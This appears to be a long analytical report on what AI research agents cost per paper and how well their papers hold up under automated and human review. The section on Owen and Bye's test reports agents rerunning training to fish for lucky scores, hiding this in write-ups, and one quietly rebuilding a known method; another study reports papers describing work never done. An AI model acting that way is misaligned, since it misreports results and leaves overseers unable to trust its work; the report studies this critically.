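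The agent resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in execution, such as missing baselines or unclear writing, but only 2 of 18 weaknesses in the idea, such as a lack of novelty. The cost was about $15 per resolved weakness. The agent fixed few weaknesses in ideas partly because it had instructions to keep the paper's central contribution and record any objection that would require replacing it. In a separate sample of 500 rejected ICLR papers, a language model attributed 48% of rejections to execution, 35% to the idea and 17% to both. If those proportions are right, this kind of revision could address all the main objections to only about half of rejected papers.

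These papers were also written by humans and had working code and a real idea. Agent-written papers often lack both, so the same $65 might improve them less.

*Prompt-to-Paper*, the bioinformatics pipeline that costs about 31 cents per manuscript, reports a much larger effect for much less money. An earlier configuration revised the text for 20 rounds and raised the score by an average of 1.66 points on the system's 100-point scale. The current one runs 60 rounds, repeats the experiments with improved code every tenth round, and raises the score by 17.96 points. The builders attribute the larger gain to the new experiments because the score rises most in the rounds that include them.

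The comparison adds both 40 rounds and new experiments, so it can't separate their effects. The builders don't give the cost of the 20-round version. They say only that 60 rounds use substantially more tokens, for an estimated total of about 1.8 million. Even if all the money went to revision, each of the 18 points would have cost less than two cents.

A price that low is a reason to doubt the system's own scoring scale. After 60 rounds, a human reviewer still noted fake references in two of the five manuscripts, but gave one of those two 8 out of 10. Another language model found that one manuscript reported a value of 21 for a quantity that can't exceed 20. Nobody outside the project scored the unrevised drafts, so there is no independent measure of the improvement.

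ResearchArena shows how misleading an agent's self-assessment can be. Kimi Code scored its research ideas higher every time it revised them, by an average of three points, but it wrote the worst papers of the three agents.

### Paying for checks

In *Spark-to-Paper*, Qian, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe their pipeline, which runs inside Claude Code and adds several layers of checking to the manuscript. To test each layer, they planted 36 unsupported claims in the source material and counted how many the system caught, which is easier to verify than a paper's quality.

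The simplest version writes the paper in a single pass. The second adds "gates", which are tests the paper must pass before moving to the next stage. One such test checks whether every reported number has a source file. The third version reviews its own edits for consistency. The last adds an adversarial review, in which separate model calls criticize the paper from different angles and then try to refute one another's objections.

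| Version | Planted claims caught | Added tokens per paper | Added cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 5 of 36 (14%) | – | – |
| With gates | 25 of 36 (69%) | 8.1 million | $5.30 |
| With gates and self-review | 29 of 36 (81%) | 1.1 million | $0.60 |
| With gates, self-review and adversarial review | 33 of 36 (92%) | 2.6 million | $1.60 |

Each row gives the increase over the row above. The single pass used 0.11 million tokens and cost $0.66, so the additions bring the total to about 11.9 million tokens and $8.16, close to the full system's average of $8.10 over eight topics.

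The gates cost the most and brought the largest improvement. The number of planted claims caught rose from 5 to 25, far too large a jump to be chance. Programs that check files use no tokens, so most of the $5.30 probably went on the extra planning, searching and rewriting needed to pass them. Self-review was the best value, at about 5 cents per additional percentage point, compared with 10 cents for the gates and 14 cents for adversarial review. But self-review and adversarial review each caught only four more claims than the version before, and with just 36 planted claims, such differences could be chance.

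Independent raters judged 57 of the problems that adversarial review raised and found that 42 were real. The system may therefore spend tokens fixing faults that don't exist, and each unnecessary change could introduce an error.

Checking also improved the references. In the full system's papers, 99.5% of references were to works that exist, compared with 81% in the single-pass papers and 97.8% in a sample of human preprints. These figures don't show whether the works support the sentences that cite them.

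These measures are more convincing than a reviewer's score because the right answer was known in advance. They are also narrower, since a paper can have real references and accurately reported numbers and still be trivial. Qian and colleagues didn't measure whether checking made the papers more likely to pass review. Planted claims may also be easier to catch than the errors agents make on their own.

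### A test against a human discovery

Another approach is to test whether the research worked, without judging the paper. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports such a test by the research group Epoch AI, which asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a new way of improving a language model after its initial training. Each agent had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access.

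The agents' target was the gain from Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human-developed method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen the paper that introduced it. 3,000 GPU-hours would cost $6,000 at $2.00 an hour, more than seven times what FARS had available per paper and hundreds of times what ResearchArena used.

After similar training times, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved at most 15% of the human method's gain. A more generous reading gives 35%, but it doesn't account for the fact that Sol's method slowed training considerably. The small improvement seems to have come from copying methods Sol already had access to. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance.

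Both agents overstated their results. They repeated almost identical training runs until random variation produced a better score, although their working notes show that they knew this would inflate the result. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. A larger budget allowed more runs, and so more chances of a lucky score. It also left Owen and Bye with more results to check by hand.

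Knowing the human paper's method helped, but no agent matched the paper's result, not even one that was given its text. GPT-6 Astra, which had probably seen the paper in training, got the best score by partly rebuilding the method without saying so. Fable 5.1 also tried to implement the method but gave up after several failed experiments. Weak ideas therefore can't be the only problem, since the agents also struggled to carry out a good one.

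The test covers only one research problem, and the target was a method that people published because it worked. Many human projects with the same budget would also have fallen short. Owen and Bye also didn't compare different budgets, so their result shows that 3,000 GPU-hours weren't enough but doesn't show whether the last 2,000 helped.

### Which spending helped, and by whose measure

| Extra spending | Added cost per paper | Result | Who or what measured it |
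|---|---|---|---|
| Faster GPUs for Codex, Zhang and colleagues | Not reported | Score fell from 4.50 to 4.26 out of 10 | Three agents that saw the artifacts |
| Larger searches and newer models, Yamada and colleagues | Not reported | Higher scores | The team's own reviewer, manuscript only |
| Five rounds of revision, *AppliedScientist* | $65 | Best revision up 1.16 out of 10 | The system's own reviewer |
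| Same | Same | Best revision up 0.65 out of 10 | Stanford reviewer, manuscript only |
| 60 rounds of revision, *Prompt-to-Paper* | At most $0.31 | Up 18 out of 100 | The system's own scorer |
| Gates and reviews, Qian and colleagues | $7.50 | Planted claims caught rose from 14% to 92% | A count against known answers |
| 3,000 GPU-hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, Owen and Bye | About $6,000 at $2.00 an hour | 15% of the human method's gain | Performance of the trained model |

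The evidence is best for checking, because it is cheap and its result doesn't depend on a reviewer's taste. Revision with outside feedback probably improves the execution of a paper that already has a sound idea, though by less than the headline scores suggest. The evidence for more computing is weakest under the strictest measures. More computing raised the scores given by a reviewer that saw only manuscripts, but faster GPUs didn't raise the scores given by reviewers who saw the code, and thousands of GPU-hours didn't produce a method as good as the human method.

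None of these tests had human reviewers score the same papers before and after the extra spending, so its effect on the pass rate and the cost per acceptable paper is unknown. Adding $65 of revision to an $8.55 ResearchArena paper makes it 8.6 times as expensive, so the pass rate would have to rise more than 8.6-fold to lower the cost per acceptable paper. The required increase is smaller when people are also paid to check the papers. If someone spends an hour checking each manuscript at $50 an hour, revision raises the total cost from $58.55 to $123.55, and the pass rate would have to rise more than 2.1-fold.

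## What human and automated reviewers make of the papers

Most of the scores in those tests came from automated reviewers. Human reviewers have judged far fewer agent-written papers, and they usually knew that agents had written them. The AI Scientist team arranged a test with stronger blinding at a workshop of the 2025 ICLR conference.

### One acceptance from three submissions

With the organisers' consent, Yamada and colleagues submitted three papers generated by the template-free system to "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", a workshop on the ways deep learning falls short in practice. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions were AI-generated, but not which. One paper averaged 6.33 out of 10, which put it in the top 45% of submissions at a workshop that accepted 70%. The organisers said they would very probably have accepted it if the team hadn't withdrawn it. The other two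 papers didn't meet the bar for acceptance.

The successful paper uses made-up arithmetic expressions to test a way to help neural networks recombine familiar parts. The method penalises large changes in the network's internal representation from one step to the next. It didn't help much and sometimes made results worse. *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) reports that the reviewers liked the clear account of a negative result but wanted a better reason to expect the method to work. Yamada, Lange and colleagues, who ran the project, found more faults, including inaccurate captions and a possible overlap between datasets.

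The reviewers approved of a modest paper at a workshop that invited negative results. One success in three attempts gives only a very rough estimate of the system's pass rate, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 91%.

A second acceptance came from Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required an AI system as first author. The acceptance is easier to interpret as the result of an experiment than as an endorsement. *Why LLMs Aren’t Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to generate a paper with six agents. Three failed during implementation or evaluation, and the conference accepted the paper from the fourth. In Science News' *A conference just tested AI agents’ ability to do science*, a scientist who had seen agent-written conference papers called them technically correct but "neither interesting nor important".

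### What selection adds to the price

The AI Scientist team chose its three submissions from 161 ideas, 30 experiments and 37 write-ups. They picked ideas that suited the workshop and looked feasible. They dropped experiments whose code failed or didn't test the hypothesis, and rejected drafts with missing citations, broken figures or the wrong length.

The table calculates the cost of the accepted paper in four ways, using the code repository's estimates for experiments and write-ups. The last row assumes someone earning $50 an hour spent half an hour on each of the 67 experiments and write-ups.

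| What the price covers | Experiments | Write-ups | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final attempt only | 1 | 1 | $20 to $25 |
| Every attempt at the accepted paper | 8 | 24 | $240 to $280 |
| Every attempt at the three submissions | 30 | 37 | $635 to $785 |
| The same, with half an hour of checking per output | 30 | 37 | $2,310 to $2,460 |

The price in the second row is right only for a laboratory that knows in advance which idea will succeed. Any other laboratory also has to pay for the two rejected submissions and the time spent choosing. A program could do some of the selection, such as spotting a missing figure, but deciding whether an experiment tests its hypothesis is harder to automate.

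### How reliable the automated reviewer is

An automated reviewer could make this selection cheaply if it were accurate enough. The AI Scientist's reviewer runs on OpenAI's o4-mini. Yamada and colleagues compared its decisions with ICLR's on 1,000 papers from 2017 to 2024, and on a set from 2025 that can't have been in the model's training data.

The human benchmark comes from the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, in which two committees judged the same papers. One committee's decisions count as correct, and the other's are graded against them. The main measure, balanced accuracy, is the average of the share of accepted papers that a reviewer also accepts and the share of rejected papers that the reviewer also rejects.

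| | Human committee | Automated, 2017–2024 | Automated, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Share of rejected papers it accepts (false positives) | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Share of accepted papers it rejects (false negatives) | 0.52 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

The balanced accuracies are close, but the human committee missed half of the good papers and let in few bad ones, while the automated reviewer missed fewer good papers and let in more bad ones. Sakana AI says on its website that the reviewer "matches human performance". This fairly describes the average, but false positives matter more for the cost of a paper.

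Suppose a pipeline writes 1,000 papers at $20 each, and 50 of them are good enough for a conference. At the 2017–2024 error rates, the automated reviewer would accept about 42 of the 50, along with 428 of the other 950. Only 9% of the papers it accepted would be good. A builder relying on its decisions would report a cost of $43 per acceptable paper, when the true cost is $400. A human committee wouldn't do much better, with 13% of its accepted papers being good, because so few of the 1,000 are good to begin with.

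These error rates come from human-written papers and may not apply to agent-written ones. Many of the papers ICLR rejects were nearly accepted, whereas a poor agent-written paper may be easy to spot. The reviewer rejected all seven manuscripts from the test by Beel and colleagues, and under its usual conference prompt it rejected all three workshop submissions. But it is given only the manuscript, so it can't detect the mismatches with code and logs that lowered every agent's scores in ResearchArena.

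This reviewer's false-positive rate, and therefore its pass rate, also depends heavily on the prompt. In a separate comparison, Yamada and colleagues added an instruction to reject when uncertain. The false-positive rate fell from 0.45 to 0.18, the false-negative rate rose from 0.15 to 0.41, and balanced accuracy barely changed. The opposite instruction raised the false-positive rate to 0.88. They kept the original prompt.

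Comparisons between systems are more reliable, as long as the same reviewer scores all of them with the same prompt. The reviewer's leniency alone can't explain why newer models get higher scores, though better prose could explain at least part of the difference.

### Google's ScientistTwo

The strongest recent case for high quality comes from a Google system described in *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026). The system received the problem from each of 107 papers accepted at ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML, another leading machine-learning conference, and had to beat the published method.

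ScientistTwo lists the weaknesses of the published method, proposes ideas for fixing them and tries the most novel ones on part of the benchmark. Ideas that do well there go on to the full benchmark. The system uses the results to revise its ideas, then removes components of the best idea to see which matter. Once the system has drafted the paper, an automated reviewer called ScholarPeer criticises the draft, and agents run further experiments to answer the criticisms. Claude Opus 4.8 does the coding.

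The system beat the published method on 86 of the 107 problems. The average gain was 25.2%, but the median was only 7.7%, because a few large gains pull up the average. In one of its papers, on forecasting from past data, the system's method had an average error of 0.189, compared with 0.194 for the published method, and did better on six of seven datasets. That improvement is real but small, like those in many human papers.

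Nam and colleagues had two automated reviewers score both the new papers and the human papers they started from. ScholarPeer had already been used to help revise the new papers, so its scores favour them. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer was not used to develop the system.

| Papers | Number | ScholarPeer score (accepted) | Stanford score (accepted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2026, human | 5 | 6.8 (60%) | 5.2 (60%) |
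| ICLR 2026, ScientistTwo | 4 | 7.0 (100%) | 5.4 (75%) |
| NeurIPS 2025, human | 38 | 6.2 (66%) | 5.5 (76%) |
| NeurIPS 2025, ScientistTwo | 33 | 7.3 (88%) | 5.6 (76%) |
| ICML 2026 spotlights, human | 64 | 6.9 (80%) | 6.1 (97%) |
| ICML 2026 spotlights, ScientistTwo | 49 | 7.6 (94%) | 5.7 (69%) |

ScientistTwo's papers get slightly higher Stanford scores than ordinary accepted papers and clearly lower scores than spotlights, the papers the conference singled out. The comparison leaves out the 21 problems on which the system failed. The Stanford reviewer is also lenient. Zhang and colleagues found that it recommended 52% of the papers ICLR rejected in 2025, so an acceptance rate of 72% across all 86 papers is less impressive than it sounds.

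Repeated reviewing shows why the independent score matters. On the ICML problems, one round of criticism and new experiments raised the Stanford acceptance rate from 49% to 73%. A second round raised ScholarPeer's rate from 80% to 94%, but the Stanford rate fell to 69%, a difference of two papers that could be due to chance. Still, the second round seems to have fitted the papers to ScholarPeer, whose feedback guided the changes, without improving them in any way the Stanford reviewer could detect.

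Human judgement is better evidence here. Nine experienced reviewers rated the 33 papers on NeurIPS problems against accepted papers written by humans. On a scale where 3 means equal, the AI-generated papers scored 3.0 overall. They did better on the choice of baselines and benchmarks (3.5) and slightly worse on the soundness of the method (2.9).

An integrity audit of 49 of the papers also found no failures. The auditors checked whether the code reproduced the scores and followed the task's rules, whether the references existed, and whether the text described the code correctly. Without the agents that repair such faults, 11 of 50 papers misdescribed their code, 19 of 1,840 references were false, and one solution broke the rules. The repair agents look for the same faults as the audit, so the perfect result is less surprising than it seems. It is still much better than the record of FARS,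 whose human reviewers flagged problems in more than a quarter of the papers they read.

An audit like this can't show whether a gain is partly luck. ScientistTwo tries several ideas on the full benchmark and keeps the best, which tends to favour ideas that scored well by chance. Testing the chosen idea on a fresh dataset would help check for this.

### What ScientistTwo costs and leaves untested

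Nam and colleagues put the average cost for 33 NeurIPS problems at $3,765 per problem, including tokens and rented machines. That is more than three times the cost of a FARS paper. Each problem took about two and a half days. If all 107 problems cost the same on average, the total would be about $403,000, or $4,700 for each of the 86 papers and $6,500 for each of the 62 that the Stanford reviewer accepted.

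ResearchArena cost only $43 per paper recommended by the same reviewer, and ScientistTwo cost 150 times as much. But the two researchers who inspected ResearchArena's papers thought none of them good enough for a leading venue, while the nine reviewers rated ScientistTwo's as good as accepted papers. The groups used different methods, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that the price per automated acceptance can miss most of what the extra money buys.

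The system also started with a good deal of help. Conference reviewers had already accepted a paper on each problem, and the human authors had chosen the datasets, the measures of success and a method to beat. The test therefore skips finding a question worth asking, which is often the hardest part of research. Gusev and Bernal Neira add that most of the evidence comes from the system's developers and that they could not find a public release of the system. An outside group would need one to repeat the test on problems it chose itself.

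### Questions without a benchmark

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents less to start from. They took the central questions of two NeurIPS submissions that were not yet public. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training set. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, with $3,000 for model calls and a separate allowance for GPUs. The original authors then graded its paper as they would a conference submission.

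The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agent did all the engineering, including literature searches, repairs to rented machines and hundreds of GPU-hours of experiments. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt to misrepresent the results. The problem was the agent's judgement. It started with reasonable ideas, often close to the human authors', but abandoned them after small tests and presented the failures as general findings. In the persona project, it planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

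More money might not have helped, because the agent spent only a little over $1,000 on one paper and about $1,200 on the other. Its own reviewing agent never recommended acceptance, and the final reviews included many of the objections that the human experts later made, but the agent mostly responded by adding caveats. It also gave too much weight to the Stanford reviewer, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

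ScientistTwo used the same Claude model, so the model alone can't explain the difference. Its scaffold makes it try more ideas, and benchmark scores show after each experiment whether it is making progress. An open question has no comparable measure. The judges also differed, since Kirgis and colleagues' graders had spent months on the question, knew that an agent had written the paper, and might have preferred their own approach. Two papers are too few to separate these explanations, though a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different scaffold failed in much the same ways.

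A larger test supports the same conclusion. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, for unpublished ideas for follow-ups to their own papers. The scientists also set the conditions a good follow-up paper would have to meet. Nine agents, which could read these conditions in advance, wrote 15 papers each, in fields such as plasma physics and materials science.

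None of the 135 papers met every condition, and 114 failed on integrity, most often because they described work the agent hadn't done or gave numbers that contradicted its records. The standard is strict because a paper fails if it misses one item. The judge was an AI based on GPT-6 Astra, and the agent running on the same model did best on integrity, with 11 passes out of 15. The judge may have favoured its own model, or the agent may have been better. Either way, the newest models failed to meet the scientists' conditions on problems outside the usual benchmarks.

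### Rigour and novelty in 936 agent studies

*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, November 2026) compared agent and human research on a larger scale. For the study, 35 laboratories ran 936 agents for twelve weeks. People supplied the hardware, budgets and topics. The agents wrote 936 studies, mostly on small language models, and reviewed one another's work.

Two Gemini models compared 202 of these studies with human preprints from the same months, without seeing the authors' names. On a 10-point scale, the agents' studies scored 2.0 points higher for experimental rigour and 0.4 lower for novelty. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) describes the result as more rigorous research with far fewer new concepts. According to Maier, however, the agents' overall advantage came entirely from one laboratory with a structured process for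 replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories didn't differ significantly from the human ones.

The gap in novelty was much wider in continual learning, the agents' most popular subject. Of 166 human papers, 90% introduced something new, such as a method, a benchmark or a phenomenon, compared with 20% of 125 agent studies. This comparison exaggerates the difference because the human papers had all passed review at major conferences and the agents' studies had not been through a similar selection. Still, conference review would have to be very selective to explain the whole gap.

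The agents were also better at checking code than at judging arguments. Their reviewers, given only the text, caught a planted or known flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. One agent instead turned 276 criticisms into programs and ran them on the original data. These tests overturned the paper's main conclusion for 77 of the 156 major criticisms and 24 of the 120 minor ones.

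### When checking costs more than writing

An automated review can be very cheap. The agents' own journal produced 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or about 4 cents each. Goyal, Parmar and colleagues (2026) report in *ScholarPeer* that a review from their system costs about $1.20 and takes ten minutes. They intend the system to assist human reviewers rather than replace them. At the expensive end, a review from the commercial service that Kirgis and colleagues used is worth $60.

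Human time costs much more, though the estimates are loose. Kirgis and colleagues estimate "a few hours" for an ordinary conference review and days for an expert's detailed assessment. Gusev and Bernal Neira allow three working days to check a long technical paper. The prices below assume three hours for an ordinary review, eight-hour days and a wage of $50 an hour. A senior researcher's time could easily cost twice as much.

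| Check | Human time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| ScholarPeer review | none | $1.20 |
| One conference review | 3 hours | $150 |
| Three conference reviews | 9 hours | $450 |
| Detailed check by an expert | 3 days | $1,200 |

If a reviewer's time costs $50 an hour, checking a paper costs more than writing it after ten minutes for an $8.55 ResearchArena paper, 18 minutes for a $15 paper from The AI Scientist, about 22 hours for a FARS paper, and 75 hours for a ScientistTwo paper. Three ordinary reviews would cost $450, which is 30 times the cost of writing the $15 paper but only 12% of the cost of running ScientistTwo.

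The cheapest papers tend to have the lowest pass rates, and someone has to check the failures too. Suppose 1,000 papers cost $15 each to write and 50 of them are good. If three people review every paper and identify all 50, each good paper costs $9,300, with $300 for writing and $9,000 for review. Screening the papers with an automated reviewer first can lower this cost, because people then read fewer of them. The next table assumes that the automated reviewer costs $1.20 per paper and has the same error rates as the AI Scientist's reviewer.

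| First filter | Papers left for people | Good papers found | Cost per good paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 50 | $9,300 |
| Automated reviewer, usual prompt | 469 | about 42 | $5,500 |
| Automated reviewer, told to reject when uncertain | about 200 | about 30 | $3,600 |

Even an unreliable reviewer is worth $1.20 here, because each paper it removes saves $450 of human time. The stricter prompt saves more but rejects two fifths of the good papers, which is sensible if another paper costs $15 but not if it costs $3,765. The figures are also calculated as if human reviewers made no mistakes, which the NeurIPS experiment shows is optimistic.

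### Who pays for the checking

The organisation that runs a pipeline pays for the tokens and GPUs, but when it submits a paper to a conference, other people do most of the checking, usually without pay. For a $15 paper, three reviewers and their employers would bear the cost of about $450 of work. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a developer can submit many papers and report only the acceptances. No one's cost per paper then includes the time reviewers spent on the rejected papers.

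The AI Scientist team spared the workshop most of this burden by choosing only three papers to submit. If it had submitted all 37 write-ups, the workshop would have had 77 papers to review instead of 43. If three reviewers had spent only one hour each on every write-up, reviewing the 37 would have taken 111 hours. At $50 an hour, that time would be worth $5,550, at least seven times the estimated cost of generating the papers.

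The preprint server arXiv has already limited its load by capping each submitter at two papers a month, a step it explained in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (October 2026). Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validation the new bottleneck in science and asks how to sustain peer review. Builders of AI research systems can also do more of the checking themselves. Reviewing and the experiments that follow from it are among the most time-consuming stages of ScientistTwo, so part of its $3,765 pays for checks that a cheaper system would leave to its readers.

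## From cost per paper to cost per researcher-hour

A price per paper is hard to judge without knowing how much human work the paper would have taken. An automated paper that costs $1,120 is expensive if a student could match it in a weekend, but cheap if a researcher would need six months. Dividing the paper's cost by the hours a person would have needed gives a cost per equivalent researcher-hour, which a laboratory can compare with what it pays its staff.

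### The conversion

Suppose a laboratory runs a pipeline that completes *N* manuscripts. For each one it pays *M* for model calls and *G* for GPU time, and its staff spend *h* hours on set-up, supervision and checking at an hourly wage *w*. The total cost is *N* × (*M* + *G* + *w* × *h*). If a share *p* of the manuscripts reaches a stated standard, the laboratory gets *p* × *N* acceptable papers. If people would have needed *H* hours for each of those, the pipeline has replaced *p* × *N* × *H* hours of work. Dividing the cost by the hours cancels *N* and leaves

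cost per researcher-hour = (*M* + *G* + *w* × *h*) ÷ (*p* × *H*).

A hypothetical pipeline spends $15 on model calls and $5 on GPU time per manuscript, and each manuscript also needs two hours of a person's time at $50 an hour. One in ten manuscripts is acceptable, and a human would need 200 hours to write an equal paper. The cost is (15 + 5 + 100) ÷ (0.1 × 200) = $6.00 per researcher-hour. Dividing only the $15 by 200 hours gives 7.5 cents, which is 80 times too low.

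The cost of model calls is the most certain term, since a good log records it to within a few percent. GPU cost can vary threefold with the assumed rental price. Few builders report how many hours their staff spent. The pass rate usually comes from a small sample. The human hours are mostly guesswork, and because the formula multiplies them by the pass rate, the two uncertainties compound.

The pass rate (*p*) and the human hours (*H*) have to refer to the same standard. A stricter standard lowers *p* but raises *H*, so the changes partly offset each other. A pipeline looks far too cheap if every manuscript that compiles counts as a success and is credited with the hours behind a conference paper. The human hours should also include time spent on papers that don't meet the standard. If researchers spend 200 hours on each submission and a conference accepts 32%, as ICLR did in 2025, each acceptance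 takes 625 hours, minus whatever they save by revising rejected papers and submitting them elsewhere.

The formula also gives a break-even condition. If the people who supervise the pipeline earn the same wage as the people it replaces, it saves money only when

*M* + *G* < *w* × (*p* × *H* − *h*).

If supervision takes longer than *p* × *H*, the right-hand side is negative, and the pipeline loses money even with free tokens and GPUs. In the example, each manuscript replaces an average of 20 hours of work and needs two hours of supervision. With a pass rate of 1% instead of 10%, it would replace an average of only two hours, the same amount of time it takes to supervise.

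### A student's paper

Beel and colleagues, who reran The AI Scientist for $6 per manuscript, estimate that an undergraduate would need at least 20 to 40 hours to produce a manuscript of similar quality. They think an experienced researcher might need 10 to 20 hours, but would probably be reluctant to produce such poor work.

The researchers spent about 25 hours of their own time on seven manuscripts, or about 3.5 hours each. Writing the experimental template took 15 hours, and initial ideas, reviewing output and refining results took about 10. They don't count the five hours they spent installing the software. The standard here is "as good as these manuscripts", so the pass rate is 100%.

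At an assumed student wage of $20 an hour, 3.5 hours of supervision cost $70, compared with $6 for the model. Supervision is therefore 92% of the $76 total. It would cost more than the model at any wage above $1.71 an hour.

| Who would otherwise write the paper | Human hours | Wage of the supervisor | Cost per hour, model calls only | Cost per hour with supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduate | 20 to 40 | $20 | $0.15 to $0.30 | $1.90 to $3.80 |
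| Experienced researcher | 10 to 20 | $50 | $0.30 to $0.60 | $9 to $18 |

By these estimates, the pipeline still takes much less human time than doing the work by hand, 3.5 hours instead of at least 10. Beel and colleagues conclude that it is 3 to 11 times faster than a human. If 70 manuscripts shared the same template, and the other tasks took as long per manuscript as before, human time would fall to about 1.6 hours each.

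The result would be 70 manuscripts of the same low quality. Beel and colleagues think an undergraduate might pass a course with one of them if the instructor didn't look closely at the code or experiments, so the $1.90 to $3.80 is the price of an hour of careless student work. By a conference's standard, the pass rate is probably zero, and the formula then gives no hourly cost.

### FARS at 100, 300 and 1,000 hours

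FARS, Analemma's system, has better data on cost and quality but no estimate of human hours, so the table below uses three assumed values for those hours. The rows use the cost of a finished manuscript, the cost per acceptable paper among all 140 reviewed papers, and the cost per acceptable paper among the 95 with at least two reviews, which is $53,200 before rounding. Each cell gives dollars and tokens per researcher-hour.

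| Standard | Cost and tokens per paper | 100 human hours | 300 human hours | 1,000 human hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished manuscript | $1,120; 130 million | $11; 1.3 million | $4; 430,000 | $1; 130,000 |
| Mean rating of 6, all reviewed papers | $9,800; 1.1 billion | $98; 11 million | $33; 3.8 million | $10; 1.1 million |
| Mean rating of 6, two or more reviews | $53,200; 6.2 billion | $532; 62 million | $177; 21 million | $53; 6.2 million |

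Besides wages, an employer pays for a researcher's benefits, equipment and office space. The comparisons here therefore assume a total cost of $75 an hour for someone who earns $50 an hour, and $150 an hour for an experienced machine-learning engineer. At $75 an hour, FARS and a human researcher cost the same per paper if the human takes 15 hours to produce an equivalent paper by the first row's standard, 131 hours by the second row's, or 709 hours by the third row's.

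The same number of hours shouldn't apply to every row. The median FARS review rating was 2 out of 10, and a person could probably write a paper that weak in much less than 300 hours, so the $4 figure makes the system look too cheap. At 30 hours, close to Beel and colleagues' estimate for a student, a finished manuscript would cost $37 per researcher-hour, slightly more than the $33 for an acceptable paper at 300 hours.

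The small sample matters as much as the choice of hours. Only two of the 95 papers succeeded, so the estimated cost per acceptable paper ranges from $15,000 to $440,000. At 300 hours per paper, that is $50 to about $1,470 per researcher-hour, so the true figure could be below a researcher's hourly cost or many times higher.

These amounts exclude reviewers' time. The 95 papers received 237 reviews. At three hours each, reviewers spent 711 hours to identify two papers that people could have written in 600 hours, if each took 300. By that standard, FARS fails the break-even condition even before the cost of tokens. Human papers need reviewers too, so the comparison is a little unfair. At ICLR's acceptance rate, three reviews of every submission would take about 28 hours per accepted paper, compared with about 355 hours for FARS.

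The table also includes GPU costs for FARS but not for the human researcher, who would need some computing to test the same hypothesis. GPUs probably account for $700 to $1,000 of the cost of each FARS manuscript. If a researcher spent the same amount on one successful paper, the extra cost of using FARS would fall from $33 to about $30 per hour at the middle standard. The correction is small because the cost of FARS also includes GPUs for the papers that fail.

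The token counts will be more useful than the dollar figures once prices change. At 300 hours, FARS uses 3.8 million tokens, or almost three million words, for each hour of acceptable work. If FARS resembles the agents with published logs, most of those tokens come from rereading the same text. Tokens account for between $3.50 and $12 of the $33 hourly cost, and GPUs account for the rest. A tenfold drop in token prices would therefore save at most about $11 per hour.

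### How long a human paper takes

Few published studies measure how many hours researchers spend on a paper, so the range of 100 to 1,000 hours relies on estimates. Beel and colleagues' figure of 10 to 40 hours is for a poor paper with one small dataset and a simple algorithm, so it is a reasonable lower limit for anything better.

Higher figures come from Kosmos, an AI system for analysing scientific data. Its developers compared three of its findings with earlier human work on the same questions. Rodriques and Hinks (2025) say in their announcement, *Kosmos*, that the human work took about four months in each case. That is about 700 hours at 174 working hours a month, but they point out that nobody knows how much of that time the original scientists spent on these findings. A scientist who spent a quarter of their working time on the project would have worked on it for about 175 hours.

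The 300-hour case, or seven and a half weeks of full-time work, is therefore plausible for a modest research result, but no direct measurement supports it. FARS papers might well take less time because each tests a single hypothesis, usually with existing models and datasets. A good graduate student might do that in 100 hours. A full conference paper with several experiments could easily take more than 300.

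These hours also give a rough estimate of spending per human paper. At $75 an hour, labour costs $7,500 for a paper that takes 100 hours, $22,500 for 300 hours and $75,000 for 1,000 hours, plus the cost of experiments. FARS's $9,800 per acceptable paper is near the bottom of that range, and its $53,200 is towards the top.

### Six months of work for $200

Kosmos appears to offer research at a much lower cost than any of these figures. A scientist gives it a dataset and an objective, and it runs for up to 12 hours. According to the technical report, *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025), an average run involves 166 data-analysis tasks and 36 literature searches. The system reads about 1,500 papers, executes 42,000 lines of code and then writes three or four reports. Each statement in a report cites either a paper or the code behind it.

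At launch, Kosmos cost $200 a run. Its developers estimated in three ways how much human work a run replaces. They counted the tasks, allowing 15 minutes to read a paper and two hours for an analysis. They asked seven scientists who had supplied research objectives how long it would have taken to reach the same findings. They also based an estimate on the three findings that people had already made.

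| Basis of the estimate | Months per run | Hours | Cost per hour at $200 a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count of papers read and analyses run | 4.1 | 713 | $0.28 |
| Poll of seven scientists | 6.14 | 1,068 | $0.19 |
| Earlier human work on three findings | about 4 | about 700 | $0.29 |

The three estimates could each be too high for separate reasons, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The count measures the work Kosmos did rather than the work a person would have needed to do. Reading 1,500 papers at 15 minutes each takes 375 hours, more than half of the total. A specialist who already knows the field might read 150 of them. If half of the analyses were also unnecessary, the human time would fall from about 710 hours to about 200, or a little over a month.

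The poll had only seven answers, with a standard deviation of 2.49 months, so the 95% confidence interval for the average is about 3.8 to 8.4 months. That interval doesn't account for any shared tendency to overestimate, and the scientists polled were collaborators who had already seen the results. Rodriques and Hinks call human estimates of time saved "intrinsically suspect" and say the six-month figure surprised them.

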